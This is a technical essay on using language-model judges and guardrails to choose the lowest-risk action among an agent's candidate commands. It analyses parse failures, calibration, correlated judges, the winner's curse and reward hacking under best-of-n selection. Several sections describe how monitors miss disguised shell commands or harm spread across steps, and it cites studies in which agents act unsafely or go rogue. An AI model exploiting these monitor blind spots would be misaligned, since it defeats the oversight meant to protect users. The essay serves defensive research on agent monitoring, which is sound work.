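A judge that sees several candidates in one prompt may favour one position, such as the first. Kwok and colleagues designed a tournament whose first round places each candidate once in position A and once in position B, so a constant preference for one position cancels on average. Kang and colleagues use the same first round and randomise the positions in the second. For listwise judging, they shuffle the candidates and present them anonymously.

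Shuffling prevents the bias from always helping the same candidate, but the bias can still make a single choice wrong. Suppose a judge always picks whichever of B and D comes first. After shuffling, it picks D half the time. The implementer could instead ask about each pair in both orders and count a changed answer as a tie. This would show when the judge's answer depends on the order, but it would double the number of calls for eight candidates from 28 to 56.

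Pointwise judging avoids this problem because each prompt contains only one candidate. The sampling order can still matter if the code breaks ties by taking the first candidate.

### Labels the parser cannot read

Judges sometimes return no usable answer. Kang and colleagues compared two versions of their judge on 1,624 saved decision points and excluded 269 of them, or 16.6%, because at least one comparison was invalid. The remaining decision points had about six comparisons each, so roughly 3% of comparisons were invalid if the failures were independent. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts. Two of the judges had missing scores, and the worse of the two had complete scores for 486 prompts.

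A small failure rate can affect many choices. Suppose 2% of labels are unreadable and the code records each of them as zero risk, below every real label. The agent then runs an unreadable candidate whenever there is one. With eight candidates, the chance of that is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

Parse failures therefore determine about 15% of choices, or about five in a task with 35 turns. With sixteen candidates, they determine 28%. A programmer can create this default by accident, for example by setting the score to 0 before parsing and not changing it when parsing fails. In the running example, if E's label is unreadable and scored as zero, the agent deletes the backups, which has a 40% chance of causing harm.

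Recording parsing failures as "low" is less harmful, because a candidate with an unreadable label then ties with any that were actually labeled low. If 70% of readable labels are low and the agent breaks ties at random, it runs a candidate with an unreadable label about 3% of the time.

Candidates without a readable label may also be riskier than average. The judge's answer to a long, complicated command may reach the output limit before the label appears, and some judges may refuse to discuss a command that looks like an attack. In either case, defaulting to "low" would favour candidates that deserve more scrutiny.

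If the parser records failures as the highest risk, the agent can choose a candidate with an unreadable label only when every other candidate is also unreadable or at the top of the scale. The agent will sometimes pass over a good candidate, but this matters little when several others are available. Discarding unreadable candidates has almost the same effect, except when all the labels are unreadable. In that case, discarding leaves the agent with nothing to run, while the highest-risk default creates a tie, which the pure rule breaks by running one of the candidates.

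Asking again reduces a 2% failure rate to 0.04% if the second attempt is independent of the first. A judge at temperature zero will probably fail the same way, so the second request should be different, for example by asking for the label alone. The parser still needs a default for repeated failures.

*AgentTrust* records unreadable JSON as medium risk with a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a person or a second policy. This is safe as long as the verdict is followed. If an implementer applied the lowest-risk rule to the risk level alone, an unreadable candidate would be chosen whenever all the others were labelled high.

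Kang and colleagues use a different fallback. They leave invalid comparisons out of the calculation, but if any candidate has no valid comparison in the first round, the agent runs the first candidate in the set. On a benchmark, this only returns the agent to its usual behaviour without a judge, but on a user's computer, the agent would run a command that the judge had not successfully checked.

An implementer can avoid many parse failures by reading the label from the token probabilities. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses a judge to produce training data, ran into parsing errors when the judge wrote out its scores. Taking the most likely score token would have avoided them. The paper instead averaged over the score probabilities, which raised the judge's result on RewardBench 2, a test of judging ability, from 0.698 to 0.744.

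A parser can misread a label without raising an error. One that returns the first risk word it finds will return "low" for "this is not low risk". *AgentTrust*'s prompt lists the allowed values in one string, "none|low|medium|high|critical", and if the judge copies that string into its answer, the same parser will return "none". A stricter parser accepts a label only if the entire field matches one of the five words. A parser can also check whether the fields agree. Kang and colleagues reject a comparison when the judge names the candidate with the lower score as the winner, and a parser for *AgentTrust*'s format could reject an answer that combines "low" risk with a "block" verdict.

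## Errors in the judge and what calibration changes

Even if the parser reads every label correctly, the judge may have rated the candidates wrongly. Researchers measure the quality of a judge's ratings by calibration and ranking accuracy. A judge is well calibrated if its stated risks match how often harm occurs, so about 5% of the actions it rates at 5% do harm. Ranking accuracy is how often the judge puts the safer of two candidates first. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

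### Two judges on the same five plans

Suppose two judges state the risk of the five disk-space plans as percentages.

| Plan | True chance of harm | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. List large files only | 0.1% | 11.6% | 0.01% |
| B. Delete old temporary files | 1% | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| C. Compress logs and delete the originals | 2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| D. "Run the cleanup script" | 15% | 11.6% | 1.5% |
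| E. Delete old backups | 40% | 11.6% | 4% |

The first judge is calibrated on this set, because the plans it rates at 11.6% do harm 11.6% of the time on average. But it doesn't distinguish between them, so the agent does no better than choosing at random. The second judge understates every risk tenfold but ranks the plans correctly, so the agent runs A and does harm in 0.1% of cases. The second judge would be dangerous under a threshold rule that accepts any stated risk up to 2%, because D would pass at 1.5% when its true risk is 15%.

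Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs the judge orders correctly, but the lowest-risk rule only needs the judge to put the safest candidate first. If the correct order from safest to riskiest is A, B, C, D, E, a judge that ranks the plans D, A, B, C, E gets seven of the ten pairs right, but the agent runs D. With a judge that ranks them A, E, D, C, B, the agent runs A, even though that judge gets only four pairs right.

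### Distortions that keep the order

As with the second judge, any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the choice the same. Let qᵢ be a score that orders the candidates correctly, and suppose the judge states rᵢ = f(qᵢ), where f is strictly increasing. If q_a < q_b, then f(q_a) < f(q_b), so the candidate with the lowest q also has the lowest r. For example, f can halve every score, square it or add ten points. It can also differ between situations. A judge that exaggerates every risk on a company's live servers still picks the same command there, as long as it applies the same f to every candidate in the set.

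This argument fails if the judge rounds its scores to a few labels. Suppose "low" means a risk below 5%. An accurate judge labels B low and D medium. The judge that understates risk tenfold labels both low, so the tie-break chooses between an action with a 1% chance of harm and one with a 15% chance.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows that judges that rank attempts about equally well can give very different results at a fixed cut-off. The judges assessed whether web agents had succeeded, and their verdicts were checked against experts' answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, a small model called Kev-4B recognised 88.0% of the successes, but only 65.3% of the attempts it called successful had succeeded. The general language models recognised 35–65% of the successes, and 77–89% of the attempts they called successful had succeeded. Yet Kev-4B's AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random success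 above a random failure, was 0.887, statistically indistinguishable from that of two of those language models.

AUROC pools pairs from different tasks, while the lowest-risk rule compares candidates for the same step. A judge could get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are dangerous and still be unable to distinguish between candidates within a task.

### Errors that differ between candidates

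Write the stated risk as rᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ, where qᵢ is now the true risk and eᵢ is the judge's error. If a is the safer of two candidates, the judge puts b first when

e_a − e_b > q_b − q_a

If the judge makes the same error on both candidates, their ranking doesn't change. It ranks D ahead of B only if its errors on the two differ by more than 14 percentage points. A difference of just 0.9 points is enough to put B ahead of A, but that mistake adds little risk.

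Some of these errors come from how familiar a command looks. *AgentTrust* examined cases where a language-model judge disagreed with hand-written rules, and found that the judge had flagged many routine but less standard commands, such as copying files to a staging server. An agent that picks the candidate rated least risky could therefore choose a familiar deletion command over one of these, even if the deletion were riskier. Disguising a dangerous command can also make it look safer. *AgentTrust*'s rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions in its larger test set, and 15.7% without the component that decodes disguised shell commands.

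Alarming words cause the opposite error. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) analysed the mistakes of AGrail, a guardrail that retrieves past safety checks to help judge a new action. In 15 cases, AGrail flagged harmless diagnostic commands because they contained terms such as "logs" and "errors". In two others, it missed harm spread across writing code, setting it up and activating it later. Under the lowest-risk rule, a false alarm about a harmless candidate can be as damaging as a miss. If the judge overestimates A's risk because its output mentions system logs, A drops out of the tie and the rule is more likely to choose D.

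Judges also tend to miss delayed harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models read recorded agent runs and predict whether the current action or a later one would be risky. Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions when predicting later actions than when judging the current one, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions were safe, so a model could miss many of the risky ones and still be right most of the time.

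Other errors come from missing information. Deleting old backups is much less dangerous if the user has another copy, but the judge can't tell from the command alone whether one exists. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the current state of the interface along with the user's instruction and the proposed action. A judge for the disk-space plans would similarly need a list of the files and the text of the cleanup script.

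Coarse labels add error even when the judge makes no mistakes. If "low" covers everything below 5%, a perfect judge labels A, B and C low, and choosing among them at random causes harm 1.0% of the time, about ten times as often as running A. If "low" covers everything below 20%, D is also labeled low and the rate rises to 4.5%.

### The chance of harm behind a low label

The share of harmful candidates that a judge labels low isn't the same as the share of low-labelled candidates that are harmful. Suppose 10% of candidates are harmful, and the judge labels 15% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones low. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are harmful and 15 of these get a low label, as do 720 of the 900 harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

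P(harmful | low) = (0.10 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.015 / 0.735 ≈ 2.0%

The low label reduces the chance of harm from 10% to 2.0%, but this result depends on how many of the generator's candidates are harmful. If 40% were harmful, a low label from the same judge would leave an 11.1% chance of harm. The calculation also assumes that the agent picks a low-labelled candidate at random, so it leaves out the winner's curse.

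*StepShield* (2026) reports measured rates for a similar calculation. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue behaviour by an agent. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of them and raised false alarms on 5.6% of harmless cases, so about 60% of its alerts were correct and a case it did not flag had a 0.4% chance of being rogue. A guard based on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue cases but raised false alarms on 78% of harmless ones, so a case it did not flag had a 5.3% chance of being rogue. The guard's catch rate was only nine points lower than the judge's, but it passed so few harmless cases that missed rogue cases made up a much larger share of those it did not flag.

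### How well judges recognise risk

The best-known early test is *R-Judge* (2024), a collection of agent interaction records that people labelled safe or unsafe. GPT-4, the best model in the first version, scored 72.29 out of 100, and humans scored 89.38. In a later version with 11 models, training on safety judgments improved results significantly, but simple prompt changes did not.

Newer judges do much better on these records but still miss many unsafe runs elsewhere. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) tested five judges on 5,219 completed agent runs from four collections. Each judge rated risk from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. They kept the original labels for two collections but revised those for TraceSafe and MCPHunt so that runs in which the agent resisted an attack didn't count as unsafe. The two judges with the best average results,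 shown in the table, are GLM-5.2, a general language model, and JEV, a model that returns only fixed-format answers with probabilities. The percentages are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Collection | GLM-5.2: unsafe runs missed | GLM-5.2: false alarms | JEV: unsafe runs missed | JEV: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 11.8% | 0.8% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| ATBench500 | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
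| TraceSafe | 40.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% | 25.1% |
| MCPHunt | 68.8% | 2.1% | 30.9% | 16.6% |

A missed run is a harmful one that the judge scored 1 or 2. A false low is a harmful candidate with the lowest label, so not every miss is a false low. MCPHunt tests whether sensitive data leaks from one service to another, often over dozens of steps. GLM-5.2 missed more than two thirds of those leaks but still judged 84.1% of all runs correctly, because most were safe.

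The table leaves out runs for which the judge gave no valid answer, and these were disproportionately unsafe. On ATBench500, the same figures imply that GLM-5.2 gave no valid answer for 69 of the 250 unsafe runs and 13 of the 250 safe ones. The other three collections show the same pattern, which is another reason not to count a missing label as low risk.

*AgentTrust* tests single actions before they run, which is closer to what the lowest-risk rule requires. The developer who wrote the rules under test was also the only person to label the main set of 300 actions, following a written rubric. The developer built a second set of 630 actions separately but added rules after it exposed gaps in the existing ones, so the rules had an advantage on that set too. In the next table, a miss is an action that should have been blocked but received "allow" or "warn".

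| Evaluator | Missed, 300 actions | False alarms, 300 actions | Missed, 630 actions | False alarms, 630 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Language-model judge (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| More severe of the two | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

*AgentTrust*'s tables show that the judge missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules did, even though it was an unmodified model from December 2024. The paper's text nevertheless describes the rules as better on every measure. The rules gave the right verdict on 95.0% of the 300 actions but the right risk level on only 73.7%. The 73.7% figure is more relevant here because the lowest-risk rule chooses by risk level.

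Judges find it harder to locate the risky step in a long run than to recognise that the run was unsafe. For *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody was attacking the agent. They made most of the unsafe runs by inserting errors into safe ones, and kept only the runs that all three annotators accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but 45.88 when it had to find the risky steps to within three steps and name the broad type of error. Part of that drop comes from having to name the type. Excluding the runs that annotators disagreed about probably made the test easier than real cases.

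*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested agents rather than judges. It varied features of 157 records from R-Judge, such as the scale of an action or whether anyone could review it first, to produce 1,249 test items. Twenty models then proposed the next action. The leading models acted unsafely on 5–7% of items where the user's request could be carried out safely, and on 27–40% where it couldn't. When a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had described the risk and its consequences in its reasoning, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

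Shang and colleagues scored these actions with a panel of language models and checked its verdicts against human labels. On 84 actions, a panel of five agreed with the humans 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.7 to 86.0). Agreement with the humans was 97.4% when the five judges were unanimous, which implies only about 62% when they were split. The judges' prompt described the specific risk to look for, which made the task easier than it would be in a working agent, where a judge has to identify the risk without that description.

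### Confidence scores

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine such models on 12 sets of text. They grouped predictions by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

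If every prediction had 95% confidence and 80% were right, the calibration error would be 15%. The best model for prompts averaged 14.4% and the best for responses 11.4%. Several models put most of their predictions above 90% confidence. On prompts designed to get round safety training, one model, WildGuard, classified very well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. These are 2024 results on text moderation, so they show only that a model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. Current judges of agents' actions may have quite different error rates.

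A judge can also write its confidence as a number, but it may use only a few values. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge built on an 8-billion-parameter model used only four values when rating agent runs, and 89% of its answers were 0.90. A larger version used 11 values. Confidence that is nearly always 0.90 can't break a tie between two candidates, even if it matches the judge's average accuracy.

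### Recalibration on known outcomes

The usual remedy for poor calibration is to fit a correction to the judge's scores using actions with known outcomes. One method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better on responses, while a method that corrects for the model's overall bias towards one label worked better on prompts. With two labels, temperature scaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can correct which ones pass a threshold but doesn't change which one the judge rates lowest-risk.

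With three labels ranked 1, 2 and 3, temperature scaling can change the order of expected risks. Suppose the judge gives one plan a 60% probability of "low" and 40% of "high", and another 15% "low" and 85% "medium". Their expected risks are 1.80 and 1.85, so the agent runs the first plan. After scaling with a temperature of 2, the expected risks are 1.90 and 1.70, so the agent runs the second. This is an improvement only if the second plan is actually safer, which a better average fit doesn't guarantee.

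A separate correction for each type of action helps the lowest-risk rule more than a single correction for all actions. Suppose records show that 12% of the deletions a judge rated at 4% risk did harm, and 3% of the downloads it rated at 6% did. Correcting each type separately changes the deletion's estimated risk to 12% and the download's to 3%, so the agent chooses the download instead of the deletion.

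Collecting enough outcomes for each type of action is difficult. Even if 300 deletions have caused no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The agent also learns outcomes only for the actions it runs, so its records cover candidates that the judge rated low-risk and provide little evidence about the ones it rejected. An implementer can fill this gap by running rejected candidates in a disposable copy of the environment, if one is available.

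### Predicting consequences first

Another remedy is to have a model predict an action's effects before the action is rated, as *SAFEPRED* does. Zhao and colleagues compared agents without predictions to agents that had to revise any action the guard blocked because of a prediction, using digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. Each cell below gives the score out of 100 without predictions, then with them.

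| Model | Digital: kept within permitted limits | Digital: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

All four models stayed within their limits better on digital tasks, but only one achieved safe success more often on household tasks. Token use was about 6.3 times higher on digital tasks and 3.2 times higher on household tasks.

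The improvement didn't depend on the predictions being right. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, its safety score rose to 90.1 while task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break rules. When they replaced the predictions with results from running the action in a sandbox, the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions. These agents revised one action at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether predictions would help a judge rank several. Under the lowest-risk rule, a judge using predictions would need one for every candidate, which would take more computation.

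### Several judges, worst label taken

An implementer can also have several judges label each candidate and keep the most severe label. Suppose the Bayes example adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, both label a harmful candidate low 0.15² = 2.25% of the time, and both label a harmless one low 64% of the time. The chance that a candidate whose final label is low is harmful then falls from 2.0% to 0.4%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it stays at 2.0%.

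Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of different models overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

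effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli studied majority votes on language tasks, so the correlation may differ for risk labels. If it were the same for the two judges in the Bayes example, both would miss the same 7.2% of harmful candidates, and a candidate they both labelled low-risk would have a 1.1% chance of being harmful. That is about half the single-judge figure, but almost three times the figure for independent judges.

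Combining different kinds of evaluator may work better. The rates for *AgentTrust*'s 129 most dangerous actions imply that the rules missed seven, the language model missed three, and only one got past both. In the larger set of 344, the rules missed 22, the language model missed six, and one got past both. These counts are too small to estimate well how correlated the two evaluators' errors are, but the misses overlap much less than they would under complete agreement. Combining the evaluators also produced more false alarms, which under the lowest-risk rule can push a useful or even a safer candidate out of first place.

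Before relying on a panel, an implementer can test it on actions known to be harmful and measure how often all the judges miss the same action. If their errors were independent, this rate would be close to the product of their separate miss rates. If it is instead close to the miss rate of the best single judge, the extra judges add almost no protection. This is especially likely when all the judges read the same incomplete description, or when a judge shares a model with the generator. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies the checking of factual claims, treats agreement among such judges as weak evidence and checks high-risk acceptances against outside sources. For plan D, the equivalent check is to open the cleanup script, since three judges that have read only its name may all label it low risk.

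## How taking the lowest label selects for underestimated risk

Even if a judge's errors average out to zero, the candidate with the lowest label will tend to be riskier than its label indicates, because a candidate can get the lowest label by being safe or by having its risk underestimated. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

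*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an executive who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, but the winning estimate can still be noticeably too favourable even when the analyst usually picks the best option. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These values come from a correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error that had put the disappointment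 at only 0.22 and 0.05.

### The size of the effect

For risk, suppose the candidates' true risks are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. The judge's label is the true risk plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Probabilities can't go below zero, so risk here is on an unlimited scale such as the log-odds of harm. The labels have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). If eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the lowest of n labels averages

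m − eₙ · √(τ² + σ²)

Only part of this reduction is real. A candidate whose label is d below the mean has a true risk that is, on average, d · τ²/(τ² + σ²) below the mean. The chosen candidate's true risk therefore averages

m − eₙ · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

The table shows both reductions for τ = σ = 1.

| Candidates | eₙ | Reduction in the label | Reduction in true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
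| 5 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

With any number of candidates, the lowest label shows twice the real reduction in risk. Sampling more candidates still lowers the true risk on average, but going from 10 to 100 lowers it by less than a further 0.7.

Less of the reduction is real when the candidates are similar. If τ is 0.5 and σ is still 1, the lowest of five labels is 1.30 below the mean, but the chosen candidate's true risk is only 0.26 below it. σ excludes errors that the judge makes equally on every candidate.

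### Correcting the labels

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains for general readers, is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule before choosing. In the normal model, this replaces a label r with

m + (r − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If a judge is calibrated on the generator's candidates, its labels in effect already include this correction, so the lowest label is right on average. But if m, τ and σ are the same for every candidate, the correction doesn't change the order of the labels, so the rule chooses the same candidate with or without it.

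The correction can change the choice when the judge is more reliable about some candidates than others. Suppose true risk averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 4. The judge gives plan B, deleting old temporary files, a label of 6, with a typical error of 2 because the command is easy to read. It gives plan D, running the cleanup script, a label of 4, with a typical error of 8 because it hasn't seen the script. The corrected labels are 6.8 for B and 8.8 for D, so the agent runs B instead of D.

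An implementer has to estimate m, τ and σ to do this, and a bad estimate can introduce a new error. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. A simpler check is to judge the chosen candidate again. If the second label's error is independent of the first label's error, the second label is free of the winner's curse, because the agent did not select on it. The second judgment therefore needs new information, such as the contents of the script.

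### The floor on harm

With word labels, the same effect puts a floor under the rate of harm. In the earlier Bayes example, 10% of candidates are harmful, and the judge labels 15% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones low. It labels 73.5% of all candidates low, so the chance that none of n candidates is low is 0.265ⁿ. A low-labelled candidate is harmful 2.04% of the time and any other candidate 32.1% of the time. If the agent breaks ties at random, it does harm with probability

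0.0204 · (1 − 0.265ⁿ) + 0.321 · 0.265ⁿ

| Candidates | Chance of harm | Share of the harm from false lows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 46% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 77% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 98% |
| No limit | 2.0% | 100% |

Extra candidates remove the cases where the agent has to run an action the judge labeled risky, but they don't remove false lows, which cause almost all of the remaining harm with five candidates. With a perfect judge, the agent would do harm only if all five candidates were harmful, which happens 0.001% of the time.

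If 90% of candidates are harmful instead of 10%, a low-labelled one is harmful 63% of the time, and drawing more samples can't reduce harm below that rate. Five candidates reduce harm from 90% to only 73%, because often none of the five is labelled low. Selection can't reduce the odds of harm by more than the ratio of the rates at which harmless and harmful candidates are labelled low, which is 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3.

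If the agent breaks ties by usefulness, sampling more candidates can increase the risk of harm. In the worst case, every false low looks more useful than every harmless candidate, so the agent runs a false low whenever there is one. Because 1.5% of all candidates are false lows, the chance of this with n candidates is 1 − 0.985ⁿ, which is 7% for five candidates, 14% for ten and 53% for fifty. With seven or more candidates, the agent does worse than if it ran a single candidate drawn at random.

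### Rare, large errors

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal model, but a real judge might be slightly wrong about most commands and completely wrong about a few, such as a disguised deletion. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets the lowest possible label whatever its true risk, and the rest follow the normal model with τ = σ = 1. The chance of drawing at least one of these mislabeled candidates is 1% with ten draws, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. If their true risk is average, taking the lowest label reduces true risk by an average of 1.08 with ten draws, 1.60 with 100, 0.84 with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. If they are riskier than average, then with enough draws the agent does worse than it would by choosing at random.

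This can happen even when the judge's average error is small. A judge with a root-mean-square error of 1 point could be exactly right about 99 candidates in 100 and wrong by 10 points about the other one. An agent that draws 100 candidates has a 63% chance of drawing at least one that the judge gets wrong, and if the error makes that candidate look safe, the agent will probably run it.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this depends on the distribution of errors. Like the other best-of-n papers discussed below, it is about choosing the highest reward, which is the same as choosing the lowest risk if reward is treated as negative risk. The mathematics carries over, but the experiments measure things like correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about harm.

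Gui and colleagues assume that true reward has upper and lower limits and that the scoring error is independent of it. In terms of risk, an extremely low label then has two possible explanations, a very safe candidate or a very large error. What matters is how much less likely a slightly larger error is:

- With normal errors, each further step away from zero is less likely than the last by a growing factor. A very large error becomes so unlikely that real safety is the better explanation, and the chosen candidate approaches the lowest possible risk.
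- With Laplace errors, which become less likely at a constant rate, the benefit of more samples levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of a Student's t-distribution, an enormous error is hardly less likely than one slightly smaller. An extreme label then says almost nothing about true risk, and the chosen candidate's risk returns to the average.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, true reward rose and then fell for all four of the heaviest-tailed error distributions, at every tested correlation between score and reward. For the lightest-tailed t-distribution, true reward was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual fall. A curve that rises throughout a test may therefore still fall later.

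Even normal errors can cause a reversal if they are larger for dangerous candidates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct and incorrect answers whose scores have different averages and spreads. In terms of risk, suppose harmless candidates have labels with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and harmful ones have a higher mean μ₁ and a larger standard deviation σ₁. The lowest harmful label catches up with the lowest harmless one at roughly

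n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₁ − σ₀)²))

If harmless labels average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, n* is about 90. Raising the standard deviation of the harmful labels to 2.5 reduces n* to about 7. The formula shows only roughly how many candidates it takes for the problem to appear. It leaves out the share of candidates that are harmful, so the crossover comes at a larger n if harmful candidates are rare.

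With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the judge in this example rates a harmless candidate below a harmful one 91% of the time, yet the rule selects harmful candidates if n is large enough. Similarly, in a simulation by Gui and colleagues, a score that ordered 83% of pairs correctly still led to a decline. Ranking most ordinary pairs correctly therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice from a large set.

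### Inference-time reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of decline reward hacking or overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), with an experimental design that later work has often copied. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward, and researchers train proxy models on preference labels it generates. They then select with a proxy and score the result with the gold model.

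Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with an adjustable strength, such as n in best-of-n. Raising the strength must increase both the average proxy reward and the distance from the generator's original distribution. Hacking occurs if there is a strength, which they call the hacking threshold, above which the average true reward is lower than at the threshold, even though the average proxy reward keeps rising.

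Their analysis replaces each proxy score with its rank among the generator's outputs. For risk, let u run from 0 for the candidate that looks most dangerous to 1 for the one that looks safest, and let h(u) be the average chance of harm at rank u. If there are no ties, the chance of harm with n candidates is

H(n) = ∫₀¹ h(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ gives more weight to candidates that look safer. With five candidates, half of all choices come from the safest-looking 13% of the generator's output, and with 100, half come from the safest-looking 0.7%. As n grows, H(n) approaches the chance of harm at the safest-looking end of the ranking, however accurate the judge is elsewhere.

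In their main theorem, Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as selection gets stronger, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. The theorem holds when true reward is bounded and non-negative, and when stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, as best-of-n does. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, steady decline, improvement followed by decline (hacking), and decline followed by improvement, which they call "reward grokking".

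The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose candidates are harmless if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and all others are harmful. The chance of harm is then 60% with one candidate, 39% with three, 90% with 100 and nearly zero with 10,000, so it changes direction twice as n grows. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove a narrower version, in which H(n) can't have more turning points than h(u). Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for best-of-n if the chance of harm changes direction at most once along the judge's ranking.

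Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. It takes a sample of outputs with known proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops changing:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r(u) is the true reward at rank u. HedgeTune rounds the solution to a whole number. If the curve turns more than once, the solution may not be the best n.

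HedgeTune can also tune two softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates each time and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For the lowest-risk rule, softer selection would mean sometimes running a candidate with a higher label. This would limit the damage from labels that are too low, but lose some of the benefit when the labels are right.

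In a toy example, Khalaf and colleagues make true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises until u = 0.92 and then falls to zero at u = 1. With the maximum true reward scaled to 1, the average true reward is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80.

They also ran two experiments with language models. In one, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy among the highest-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, a tuned soft best-of-n did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates. The other experiment followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, with small proxy models scoring 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, and tuning recovered the peak. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, choosing at random worked best.

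### How often real reward models fail this way

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports large drops in accuracy when a small language model sampled up to 512 answers per question. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Such failures were less common in Gui and colleagues' tests of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. Responses in the top eighth by score were worse than average in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. One model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points with 32. Three others did worse than a random choice with as few as two candidates, and were down 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32.

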